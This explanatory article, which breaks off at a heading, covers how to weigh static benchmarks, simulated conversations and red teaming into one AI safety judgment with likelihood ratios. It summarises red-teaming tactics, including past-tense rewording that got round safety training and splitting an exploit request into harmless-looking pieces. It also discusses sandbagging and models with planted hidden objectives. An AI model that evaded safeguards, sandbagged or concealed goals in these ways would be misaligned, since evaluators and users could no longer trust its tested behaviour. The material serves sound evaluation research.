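# Combining red teaming, simulated conversations and static benchmarks into one safety judgment

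## The three kinds of test and the claim they must support

AI safety evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems for harmful behaviour, usually before their developers release them. For large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, evaluators rely mainly on three kinds of test. A static benchmark is a set of prompts that is the same for every model, with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. A simulated conversation is a dialogue of several turns in which another model or a script plays the user. Red teaming is a search for harmful behaviour by people or programs that adapt to the model's answers.

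Developers often run all three kinds of test on one model and get results that seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model with two levels of safeguards, contains an example. The model gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of simulated conversations on the same subject. Deciding whether such a model is safe enough requires one judgment, which cannot be reached by averaging the two percentages because they measure different things.

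### Static benchmarks

A static benchmark is a set of prompts written or collected before testing starts, and the model's answers don't change them. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares the method to a student taking an exam. The evaluator sends each prompt, a scorer marks each answer as harmful or not, and the result is a percentage. Anthropic's main set covers 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages, and Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of the harmful prompts. Because every model faces the same prompts, an evaluator can compare two models, or two versions of the same model, and can repeat the test cheaply. The US standards agency NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but says they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

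A static benchmark contains only the tests its designers thought of. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers defined in advance. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, and two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. About 89% of the benchmarks use fixed data, 68% consist of single exchanges, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and warn that the counts are only indicative, but the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain.

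They also found that 79% of the benchmarks report mainly a pass-or-fail percentage, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity. In the rest, a clumsy scam email and a full plan for emptying someone's pension would each count as one failure.

A model's response can depend on the wording of a request as well as its subject. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. Testing with only present-tense requests would not have revealed this. The report also describes an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed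 close to those of more reliable versions.

Benchmarks can include prompts gathered by other methods. OpenAI compared its model GPT-6 Astra with an earlier one on difficult requests taken from real use and human red teaming. Such requests make a benchmark harder, but it is still a fixed list. Red-teamers found their prompts by adapting to a particular model, and a different model may need a different approach.

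### Simulated conversations

Some harms develop only over several messages. A person who wants help with a scam may begin with an innocent question about invoices and reveal the purpose ten turns later.

To test for this, Anthropic's policy experts write a specification of a user's persona, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then plays that user in a multi-turn conversation with the tested model. The grading covers the whole conversation and follows a rubric specific to the risk area, which is why Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas. The reported figure is the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so a single bad answer fails the conversation.

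The number of conversations can make such a test look broader than it is. Anthropic's suite on influence operations (the covert manipulation of public opinion) generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios, so its 160 conversations cover only 16 kinds of user.

Reviewers who read Anthropic's transcripts noticed two faults that single prompts rarely expose. The model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Both are failures to hold a judgment over time. A simulated user can expose them because it reacts to what the model has just written, but it has to stay in the role its specification gives it. Unlike a red-teamer, it can't abandon that persona, start again with a better one and keep going until something works.

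### Red teaming

In cybersecurity, red teaming means breaking into networks and software. CSET (2024) found that people at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, nearly always used "AI red teaming" more narrowly, to mean prompting a language model to make it misbehave. The tester reads each answer, drops the prompts that fail and builds on those that partly work. Bengio and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage over benchmarks, since a team can design inputs for a particular system and search for its worst behaviour.

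Programs can do this too. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacking model could make up to 400 calls to the target. The test notified it when the safeguards blocked a request, and let it rewind to an earlier point and try another approach. An automatic check then verified whether the attack had worked. Human testers from the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain working exploits for publicly known software vulnerabilities.

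Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scorer judges to have produced the harmful behaviour. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks from 6,500 requests. Dividing 11 by 6,500 gives 0.17%, but this is not a usable success rate because most of the requests were steps towards a break, not separate tries at one. A better unit is the campaign, one complete red-teaming effort from a fresh start, which counts as one trial however many prompts it uses. Comparisons can easily mislead even when the unit is clear. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them.

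Bengio and colleagues stress that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team finds nothing. The outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. CSET adds that it also depends on the tester's expertise and even their mood that day.

### The construct and the scorer

These tests all assess safety through constructs, which are properties that a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly, such as unwillingness to help with fraud. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to define the construct precisely before testing, because the definition limits what they may later claim. It also distinguishes tests that fail to measure the construct from tests that measure it well,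 but under conditions that do not carry over to real ones.

The final percentage depends on a scorer, which is the person, model or rule, with its rubric and threshold, that decides whether each of the model's answers is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge that testers actually use from the criteria they would ideally apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a written policy. The judge is always an imperfect stand-in for those criteria. They also point out that a scoring rule can be exact and have nothing to do with safety, as it would if a tester defined an unsafe answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus".

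The real disputes are about the threshold for counting an answer as harmful. In Anthropic's single-prompt test, the model declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug but then described how to make injecting safer. The scorer counted such answers as harmful because of their procedural detail, even though many discouraged drug use. Anthropic deliberately sets a strict threshold to see more kinds of failure. With a laxer one, the same answers would have scored above 94.67%.

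The single self-harm prompts are scored by a "harmless" rate and the conversations by an "appropriate" rate, which can be a more demanding standard. For instance, Anthropic's reviewers objected to replies that discouraged self-harm but acknowledged that it can bring relief. Some of the gap between 99.30% for single prompts and 60% for conversations may therefore come from the rubric rather than the length of the conversation. The conversational figure also has a margin of 14 points either way, so the gap could be as small as about 25 points.

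Evaluators who want to score automatically tend to test whatever a machine can mark easily, so the International Network advises checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The organisers of the red-teaming contest at DEF CON in 2024 had no standard definition of a flaw, so they settled on behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model should behave. A team of judges spent the weekend reading every submission by hand.

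### Three different quantities

Suppose that everyone agrees on the construct and the scorer. The tests would still estimate different quantities.

A static benchmark estimates the harm rate on its own list. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model answers prompt *i* harmfully, the quantity for a list of *n* prompts is

(*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*) / *n*.

A static benchmark score describes results on the *n* prompts tested. Extending it to the wider population of prompts that the list might represent requires further statistical inference, which is why NIST treats "generalized accuracy" as a quantity to estimate with an explicit statistical model.

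Simulated conversations estimate the probability that a dialogue with a modelled user contains at least one harmful answer. That probability depends on the mix of users and the length of the dialogue.

Red teaming estimates the probability that a campaign with a given effort finds at least one harmful answer. For the same attacker and method, more effort can only raise this probability, since an attacker with 20 hours can do everything possible in two hours and then continue. An attack success rate is therefore incomplete unless the effort is reported with it.

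An artificial example shows how far apart the three can lie. Let every attempt to get help with fraud have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of all the others:

- one prompt with one attempt: 0.1%
- a conversation with ten attempts: 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%
- a campaign with 1,000 attempts: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%

All three figures could be true of one unchanged model, so results can differ this much without any of them being wrong. Real attempts are not independent, though. A red-teamer learns from failures, which raises the last figure, while a model that refuses one version of a request may well refuse close variants, which lowers it.

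The rate of harm in actual use is a separate quantity. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability". To estimate exposure in use, they propose multiplying the share of prompts that the model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real traffic. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts about hate and toxicity. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, those subjects made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. This gives roughly one unrefused self-harm query in every 90,000 queries, and one about hate and toxicity in every 15,000. The failure rate is about twice as high for hate and toxicity as for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high.

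Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This makes sense for the risk per harmful request, because real users may phrase requests more cleverly than those in the benchmark. It does not hold for the risk per query of any kind, since their own multiplication gives numbers far below the benchmark rate.

### The parts of a usable claim

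No percentage can support or refute the claim "the model is safe". The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore has developers state a more specific claim before they collect evidence. A developer first turns a policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, and specifies which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. The developer then collects red-teaming results, static evaluations and automated robustness tests. A safety case also starts with a claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and supports it with a structured argument and evidence. To weigh tests against each other, a claim needs five parts.

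A harm category such as "fraud" or "election interference" is too vague until someone settles the borderline cases. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Anthropic's model wrote the scene but withheld the script of the call. Whether such a partial response passes depends on how the category is defined. In Anthropic's newer tests on influence operations, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful.

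**Users.** A claim about adults who use a free chat service does not cover a criminal group with its own programmers.

Anthropic tested its models through its API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt used on claude.ai. With the system prompt, the rate of appropriate responses in self-harm conversations rose from 60% to 94%. On election integrity it went from 90% to 88%, but the change was well within the margin of error. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a result from one setting holds in another, or that a product's system prompt will help with every harm.

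**Attacker effort** includes time, number of requests, skill and access to other tools. In four of the sessions Trajectory Labs reported, the testers got a working exploit only after a second, weaker model supplied critical steps. Those sessions are consistent with the claim that Fable 5.1 alone will not deliver an exploit. They cast more doubt on the claim that it contributes nothing to one, although Anthropic expects that weaker models would have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

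**Tolerated rate.** No finite test can establish that the rate of harm is zero, so the claim must include a number and a unit, such as one conversation in 100 or one campaign in ten. The tolerated rate also determines which tests are worth running. A benchmark of modest size can support a claim about a common harm, but Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no benchmark of feasible size can support one about a very rare harm.

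A claim about ordinary use is quite different from a claim about determined misuse. It concerns how many of the conversations people actually have go wrong. Simulated conversations provide the most direct evidence of this if the simulated users resemble real ones, and a benchmark also provides evidence if its prompts come from real traffic. A red team's success proves that the harm is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. For example, the Trajectory testers got useful pieces out of Fable 5.1 by splitting their task into harmless-looking requests and never showing the model the overall aim, something few people would do by accident.

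Red teaming is the direct evidence on determined misuse, because it tests what someone can achieve with a stated amount of effort. One reproducible success refutes the claim that nobody can misuse the model in that way. A benchmark with no failures adds less, because an attacker can try prompts that aren't on its list, but it does rule out the possibility that the model helps anyone who asks plainly.

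### An invented case: a public assistant and fraud

A company plans to offer a free assistant to adults on its own website. The assistant must not help with fraud, which the company defines as supplying text, plans or technical steps that a person could use to cheat someone out of money. Explaining how a common scam works, so that people can recognise it, does not count. The evaluators write down two claims before testing:

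- *Ordinary use.* Of the conversations on the website in which a member of the public raises a subject related to fraud, no more than 1 in 100 contains a harmful answer.
- *Determined misuse.* A skilled person who works alone for up to two days gets a harmful answer in no more than 1 campaign in 10.

They then run four tests.

| Test | What counts as one trial | Trials | Harmful results | Observed frequency |
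|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | one prompt | 520 | 0 | 0% |
| Simulated conversations | one dialogue | 300 | 4 | 1.3% |
| Human red teaming | one campaign | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Automated red teaming | one campaign | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The simulated conversations were just above the limit for ordinary use, and one fewer harmful dialogue would have put them exactly on it. The human campaigns were at four times the limit for determined misuse, based on five trials. Supporters of release can cite 520 clean answers and ten failed automated attacks, while opponents can reply that the fixed prompts were too plain, the attacking program was too weak, and two people have already succeeded. Pooling all the tests gives 6 harmful results in 835 trials, or 0.7%. This low figure is meaningless because one trial may be a single prompt and another may be two days of a person's work.

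## How much a single test result should change the judgment

Evaluators can take each of the invented assistant's tests separately, rather than pooling the results, and work out how far each result should change their belief that the risk is unacceptable. The likelihood ratio measures this change. It is the probability of the result if the risk is unacceptable, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio above 1 counts against the model, a ratio below 1 counts in its favour, and a ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

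### Odds and likelihood ratios

The ratio works on odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and a probability of 80% to odds of 4. The rule for updating them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a probability.

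Doctors use the same rule to interpret diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive in 72% of men who have the cancer and 7% of men who don't. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.72/0.07, or about 10. If an 80-year-old patient had an 80% chance of cancer before the test, a positive result raises his odds from 4 to 1 to about 41 to 1, a probability of 98%. The same result raises a 25-year-old's chance from 0.5% to just under 5%.

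Starting odds also matter in AI evaluation. A developer and a critic can agree on the likelihood ratio of a red-team report and still disagree about how safe the model is, because they started with different odds.

*Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of laboratory tests for a grapevine disease, gives a conventional scale for reading the ratios. Those above 10 or below 0.1 are large and often conclusive, those from 5 to 10 or 0.1 to 0.2 are moderate, and those from 2 to 5 or 0.2 to 0.5 are small but sometimes important.

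### What a clean result is worth

Kaur applies this reasoning to the result that developers most like to cite, a test with no harmful answers. Let *q₁* be the elicitation rate under unacceptable risk, meaning the probability that one trial brings out the harm if the risk is unacceptable, and let *q₀* be the same probability if the risk is acceptable. The chance that *n* independent trials all come back clean is (1 − *q₁*)ⁿ in one case and (1 − *q₀*)ⁿ in the other, so the likelihood ratio is

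[(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ.

These rates depend on the test as well as the model. Different prompts or a stricter scorer would change both rates even if the model stayed the same.

On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, the effect of a run with no harmful answers depends heavily on which harmful-answer rates count as unacceptable and acceptable. If those rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.073 and lowers a 50% belief that the risk is unacceptable to 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the belief falls only to 44%. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers on average, so a clean run would be surprising. A model with a 0.1% rate would average about half a harmful answer per run and has a 59.4% chance of giving none.

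Evaluators who don't want to choose two rates can report an upper bound instead. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. For 520 clean prompts, solving (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, and dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer. With 2,100 clean prompts, the bound is 0.14%. The bound is easy to publish, yet Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure with no interval around it. A bound of 0.57% doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model's harm rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on the starting odds.

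Kaur rearranges the formula to calculate how many clean, independent prompts a developer needs before making a given claim. In these calculations, the acceptable rate is always half the unacceptable rate.

| Claim | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of unacceptable risk fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the unacceptable rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
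| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites in the analysis has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every claim in the 1% column, but only enough for a factor of two at 0.1%. With a practical limit of 100,000 prompts, even a factor of two is unattainable when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%.

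In the second row, a model with a 1% harm rate would pass the 299-prompt test 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would pass 22% of the time. A pass therefore cuts the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of about 4.5, not the factor of 20 that the 5% figure might suggest. An evaluator comparing two models needs about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model has halved a 1% harm rate.

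### One harmful answer against a clean run

Kaur shows that whether one confirmed failure outweighs many clean answers depends on how common the harm would be. With 520 prompts, and the acceptable rate again set at half the unacceptable one, a clean run and a run with one harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, the run with the harmful answer is stronger evidence. At 0.1%, it multiplies the odds that the model's rate is unacceptable by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77.

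When the unacceptable rate of harmful answers is twice the acceptable rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a run with one harmful answer if the unacceptable rate is above 0.133%. From about 0.27% upwards, one harmful answer in 520 counts in the model's favour. For example, if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, an unacceptable model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one two or three, so a single harmful answer fits the acceptable model better.

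A reproduced failure is strong evidence against a claim that the model *cannot* produce the harm. If it has a 5% chance of being a false finding, its likelihood ratio against that claim is 1/0.05, or 20. A clean benchmark result has a ratio close to 1 on the same question, because a model capable of a rare harm would usually pass too.

### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula assumes independent trials, but benchmark designers often write one request and then vary it, so the results tend to go together. The standard correction comes from survey statistics. If prompts come in groups of *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, then *n* prompts carry about as much information as

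*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts shrink to 274, and the ratio for a clean run at 1% against 0.5% moves from 0.073 to 0.25.

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula is a shortcut. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group, is more accurate. For the same groups and correlation, it gives a ratio of 0.16 and raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 0.82%. So the same clean run counts as large, moderate or small evidence on the conventional scale, depending on how the evaluator treats the grouping.

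The correction can be much larger. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in four sets of attacks by similarity of meaning and compared the number of groups with the number of prompts. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. For 520 prompts, a factor of 1.3 would leave 400 independent samples and a ratio of 0.13, while a factor of 5.6 would leave 93 and a ratio of 0.63. The largest corrections may be too large, because the method assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate and was tested on only two small, older models.

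Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation directly on tests of ability. It was 0.74 among mathematics questions generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 among programming tasks taken from the same software project. With groups of ten, the shortcut gives ratios of 0.71 and 0.14 respectively for a clean run of 520. Refusals may be correlated differently from mathematics questions, but this range is a good reason not to choose 0.1 just because it is customary.

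Evaluators can't estimate *ρ* from a clean run, because all its results are the same, so they have to take it from earlier models that failed some of the prompts. A few earlier models can be enough. Qiu used ten earlier systems to predict how much less precise a typical new system's score becomes when the tasks come from fewer projects, and was within 3% as long as there were at least two projects. The interval also has to account for the groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared methods for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

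Asking a model to score the same answer repeatedly adds little information, because the model may make the same mistake each time. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Why a high attack success rate is not enough

The formula also covers red teaming, with campaigns in place of prompts. Kaur uses it to argue that an attack's value as evidence should be measured by the difference between *q₁* and *q₀*, not by its success rate.

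If an attack breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. On a benchmark where unacceptable models respond unsafely to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe response to lower the odds as much. If a second attack breaks 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because the scorer counts harmless scraps of information as successes, five failed campaigns in a row lower the odds slightly less than one failed campaign with the first attack. If an attack breaks 90% of both groups, a failed campaign provides no evidence.

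The same is true when an attack works. A success with the 90%-and-10% attack multiplies the odds by nine, while a success with the 90%-and-85% attack multiplies them by only 1.06. The less selective attack may still help a developer find faults to repair, but it is nearly useless for deciding which models to release. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of safety, and part of the answer is that nobody can interpret *q₁* without *q₀*.

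### Why a campaign is one trial

For red teaming, *n* is the number of campaigns, not prompts, because each prompt depends on the last answer. A second campaign counts separately only if it uses a different person or random seed. Kaur thinks people are most likely to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour by counting prompts as trials. With elicitation rates of 20% and 10% per campaign, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.89, which is very weak evidence. If that campaign used 100 prompts, counting them as 100 trials would give a ratio of 0.000008.

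Published benchmark results can also be unclear about what was counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. As Kaur points out, readers therefore cannot work out the share of harmful responses, which matters because users receive individual responses.

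### Positive controls

A failed search is weak evidence that a fault is absent unless the same search usually finds the fault when it is present. Evaluators measure this rate, *q₁*, on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. AI companies routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests detect the fault.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a set of models with planted hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. It cites an earlier experiment in which four teams searched a model for a hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. The best estimate of *q₁* is therefore 75%, but with only four teams the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%.

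The control's fault must also be hard enough to detect. *AuditBench* excludes models that freely confess their fault, because they are poor stand-ins for a model that conceals one. Using a model that confesses as the control would inflate *q₁* and make every later clean result look like stronger evidence than it is.

Sometimes the planted fault barely shows. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than a comparison model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.

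One control is not enough if the fault can take several forms. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports both error rates for a check on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents its abilities or tendencies in a test. The researchers set the check to flag 10% of genuine models. When they simply told models to sandbag, it flagged 10 of 11 runs of "targeted" sandbagging and 2 of 11 runs of "uniform" sandbagging. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 for the targeted kind and 1.8 for the uniform kind. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.10 for targeted sandbagging and 0.91 for uniform, so it cuts the odds of targeted sandbagging about tenfold but barely changes the odds of uniform sandbagging.

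A positive control can also show that a test is too weak for a clean result to be reassuring. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit for the advantage a model gains when a benchmark's questions have leaked into its training data. In simulations with a planted ten-point advantage, the full procedure detected it in 5% of audits on one benchmark and 11% on another. Even if the audit never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the odds of such an advantage by only 5% on the first benchmark and 11% on the second.

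Estimating *q₀* is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when no estimate is available. This is cautious for a clean result, since a higher *q₀* makes it less reassuring, but incautious for a successful attack, which becomes weaker evidence against the model. The estimate of *q₁* may also be too high for the model under test if that model, unlike the control, recognises tests and behaves better in them.

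### How much evidence a decision needs

The evidence a decision needs depends on which mistake would be worse. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is the better choice if the odds of unacceptable risk after the test are no higher than 1/*L*. Kaur derives from this that the likelihood ratio must be no higher than

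1 / (*L* × odds before the test).

If a bad release does 100 times as much harm as a delay and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. Reaching that takes 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01% (bottom row of the table above).

Suppose the company with the invented assistant decides that a bad release would be ten times as bad as a delay. Starting from even odds, it needs a ratio of at most 0.1. The 520 clean prompts meet that threshold if they are independent (0.073) but not if they come in groups (0.25). A manager who started with a 20% belief that the risk was unacceptable would need a ratio of at most 0.4, so either figure would be enough. The company should therefore write down *L* and the starting odds before it sees the results, because afterwards anyone can choose values that support the decision they wanted.

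### From test prompts to real users

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and less than 0.06 with the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result.

The finding is narrow because the real queries came from ordinary use, and benchmarks of harmful requests are supposed to differ from that. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. The mathematical point is firmer. Without some assumption that links the test prompts to real ones, a clean run puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use. For the invented assistant, the 0.57% bound applies to prompts like the 520, not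 to fraud-related conversations on the company's website.

The harm rates in the table and the elicitation rates in the examples of strong and weak attacks are assumptions, either chosen for illustration or taken from sparse published estimates. Not all eight test suites measure harm. One tests whether models refuse too much, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms with far fewer trials than the formula implies. If they could, testing could establish more than the analysis suggests.

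### The four results of the invented case

When a test with *n* trials produces *k* harmful results, each harmful result contributes *q₁*/*q₀* and each clean one (1 − *q₁*)/(1 − *q₀*):

likelihood ratio = (*q₁*/*q₀*)ᵏ × [(1 − *q₁*)/(1 − *q₀*)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The elicitation rates below are as invented as the results.

| Test | Rate if risk is unacceptable | Rate if risk is acceptable | Harmful results | Likelihood ratio | Belief in unacceptable risk, starting from 50% |
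|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | 1% | 0.5% | 0 of 520 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Simulated conversations | 2% | 0.5% | 4 of 300 | 2.9 | 74% |
| Human red teaming | 60% | 10% | 2 of 5 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Automated red teaming | 20% | 10% | 0 of 10 | 0.31 | 24% |

The calculations are:

- *Static benchmark:* (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰ = 0.073 for independent prompts. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the exponent falls to 274 and the ratio becomes 0.25.
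- *Simulated conversations:* 4⁴ × (0.98/0.995)²⁹⁶ = 256 × 0.01115 = 2.9.
- *Human red teaming:* 6² × (0.4/0.9)³ = 36 × 0.088 = 3.2.
- *Automated red teaming:* (0.8/0.9)¹⁰ = 0.31.

Each row starts from 50% rather than from the previous row's result. The benchmark and the conversations test the claim about ordinary use, and the two kinds of red teaming test the claim about determined misuse. Multiplying the ratios from tests of the same claim is valid only if the tests' errors are independent.

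All four ratios count as small on the conventional scale. Each side in the company was citing results that should have shifted both sides' judgments somewhat but convinced neither. For example, after ten failed automated campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 26%, well above the 10% that the claim allows.

The results that count against the model are also fragile. If the scorer had passed one of the four harmful conversations, the ratio would have dropped from 2.9 to 0.70, which favors the model. If all four conversations came from one scenario, they would be closer to one finding than to four. If the human campaigns had produced one success instead of two, the ratio for them would have been 0.23.

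The ratios are just as sensitive to the assumed rates. The conversation ratio compares a model at 2%, twice the tolerated rate, with a model at 0.5%, half of it. A model at exactly 1% would also be acceptable under the claim, and comparing 2% with 1% gives a ratio of 0.79, because the observed 1.3% is closer to 1%. For the human campaigns, if a more skilled team could break 90% of unacceptable models, the same two successes would be evidence for the model, with a ratio of 0.11, because such a team should have succeeded four or five times against an unacceptable model. Two successes in five would be unusual at either 90% or 10%, which suggests that the true rate is between them and that neither hypothesis describes the model well.

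Some reviewers conclude that the numbers are not worth giving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio expresses. They reported the answers in words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real disputes were about what the tests measured. The two reviewers who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that its results were not directly useful.

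Their objection is strongest when the rates are guesses, as they are here. The company could replace some of the guesses with measurements. It could run the benchmark and the simulated conversations on older models whose harm rates in real use it already knows, including both acceptable and unacceptable models. For the red teaming, it could give fresh teams and fresh runs of the attacking program the same two-day brief against a model trained to help with fraud and against one that experts had already accepted. This is expensive, and a modest number of trials would still leave the rates uncertain. If six of ten human campaigns succeeded against the model trained to help with fraud, the 95% interval for *q₁* would run from 26% to 88%. Over that interval, with *q₀* fixed at 10%, the ratio for two successes in five ranges from about 0.2 to 4.7.

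## Checking whether the methods measure the same thing with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

The invented company treats all four of its tests as evidence about one construct, the model's willingness to help with fraud. If the tests measure different things, a clean benchmark result doesn't contradict a successful red-team attack, and there is no conflict to weigh. Results for one model can't show whether the tests measure the same thing. An evaluator has to give the same tests to many models and see whether the models that do badly on one test also do badly on the others.

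### The procedure

This check comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test combines a construct, which they called a trait, with a method. For example, a multiple-choice test of mechanical knowledge measures partly that knowledge and partly skill at multiple-choice tests, which is the method effect.

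Nobody can separate the two parts with one construct or one method. If two fraud tests agree, they may both be measuring willingness to help with fraud, or the same lenient scorer may have marked both. Campbell and Fiske therefore require at least two constructs, each tested by at least two unlike methods on the same subjects. The evaluator then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The table of correlations is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, and it contains four kinds of value:

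| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Same construct** | Reliability: the test's agreement with a repeat of itself | Agreement between unlike tests of one construct (the "validity diagonal") |
| **Different constructs** | Overlap that may come from the shared method ("heterotrait-monomethod") | Overlap with neither construct nor method in common ("heterotrait-heteromethod") |

Campbell and Fiske reprinted 1934 data on schoolchildren that contain a very large method effect. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

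The methods should share as little as possible, including data sources, observers and scoring. Two benchmarks that paraphrase the same requests are so similar that their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

### The four criteria

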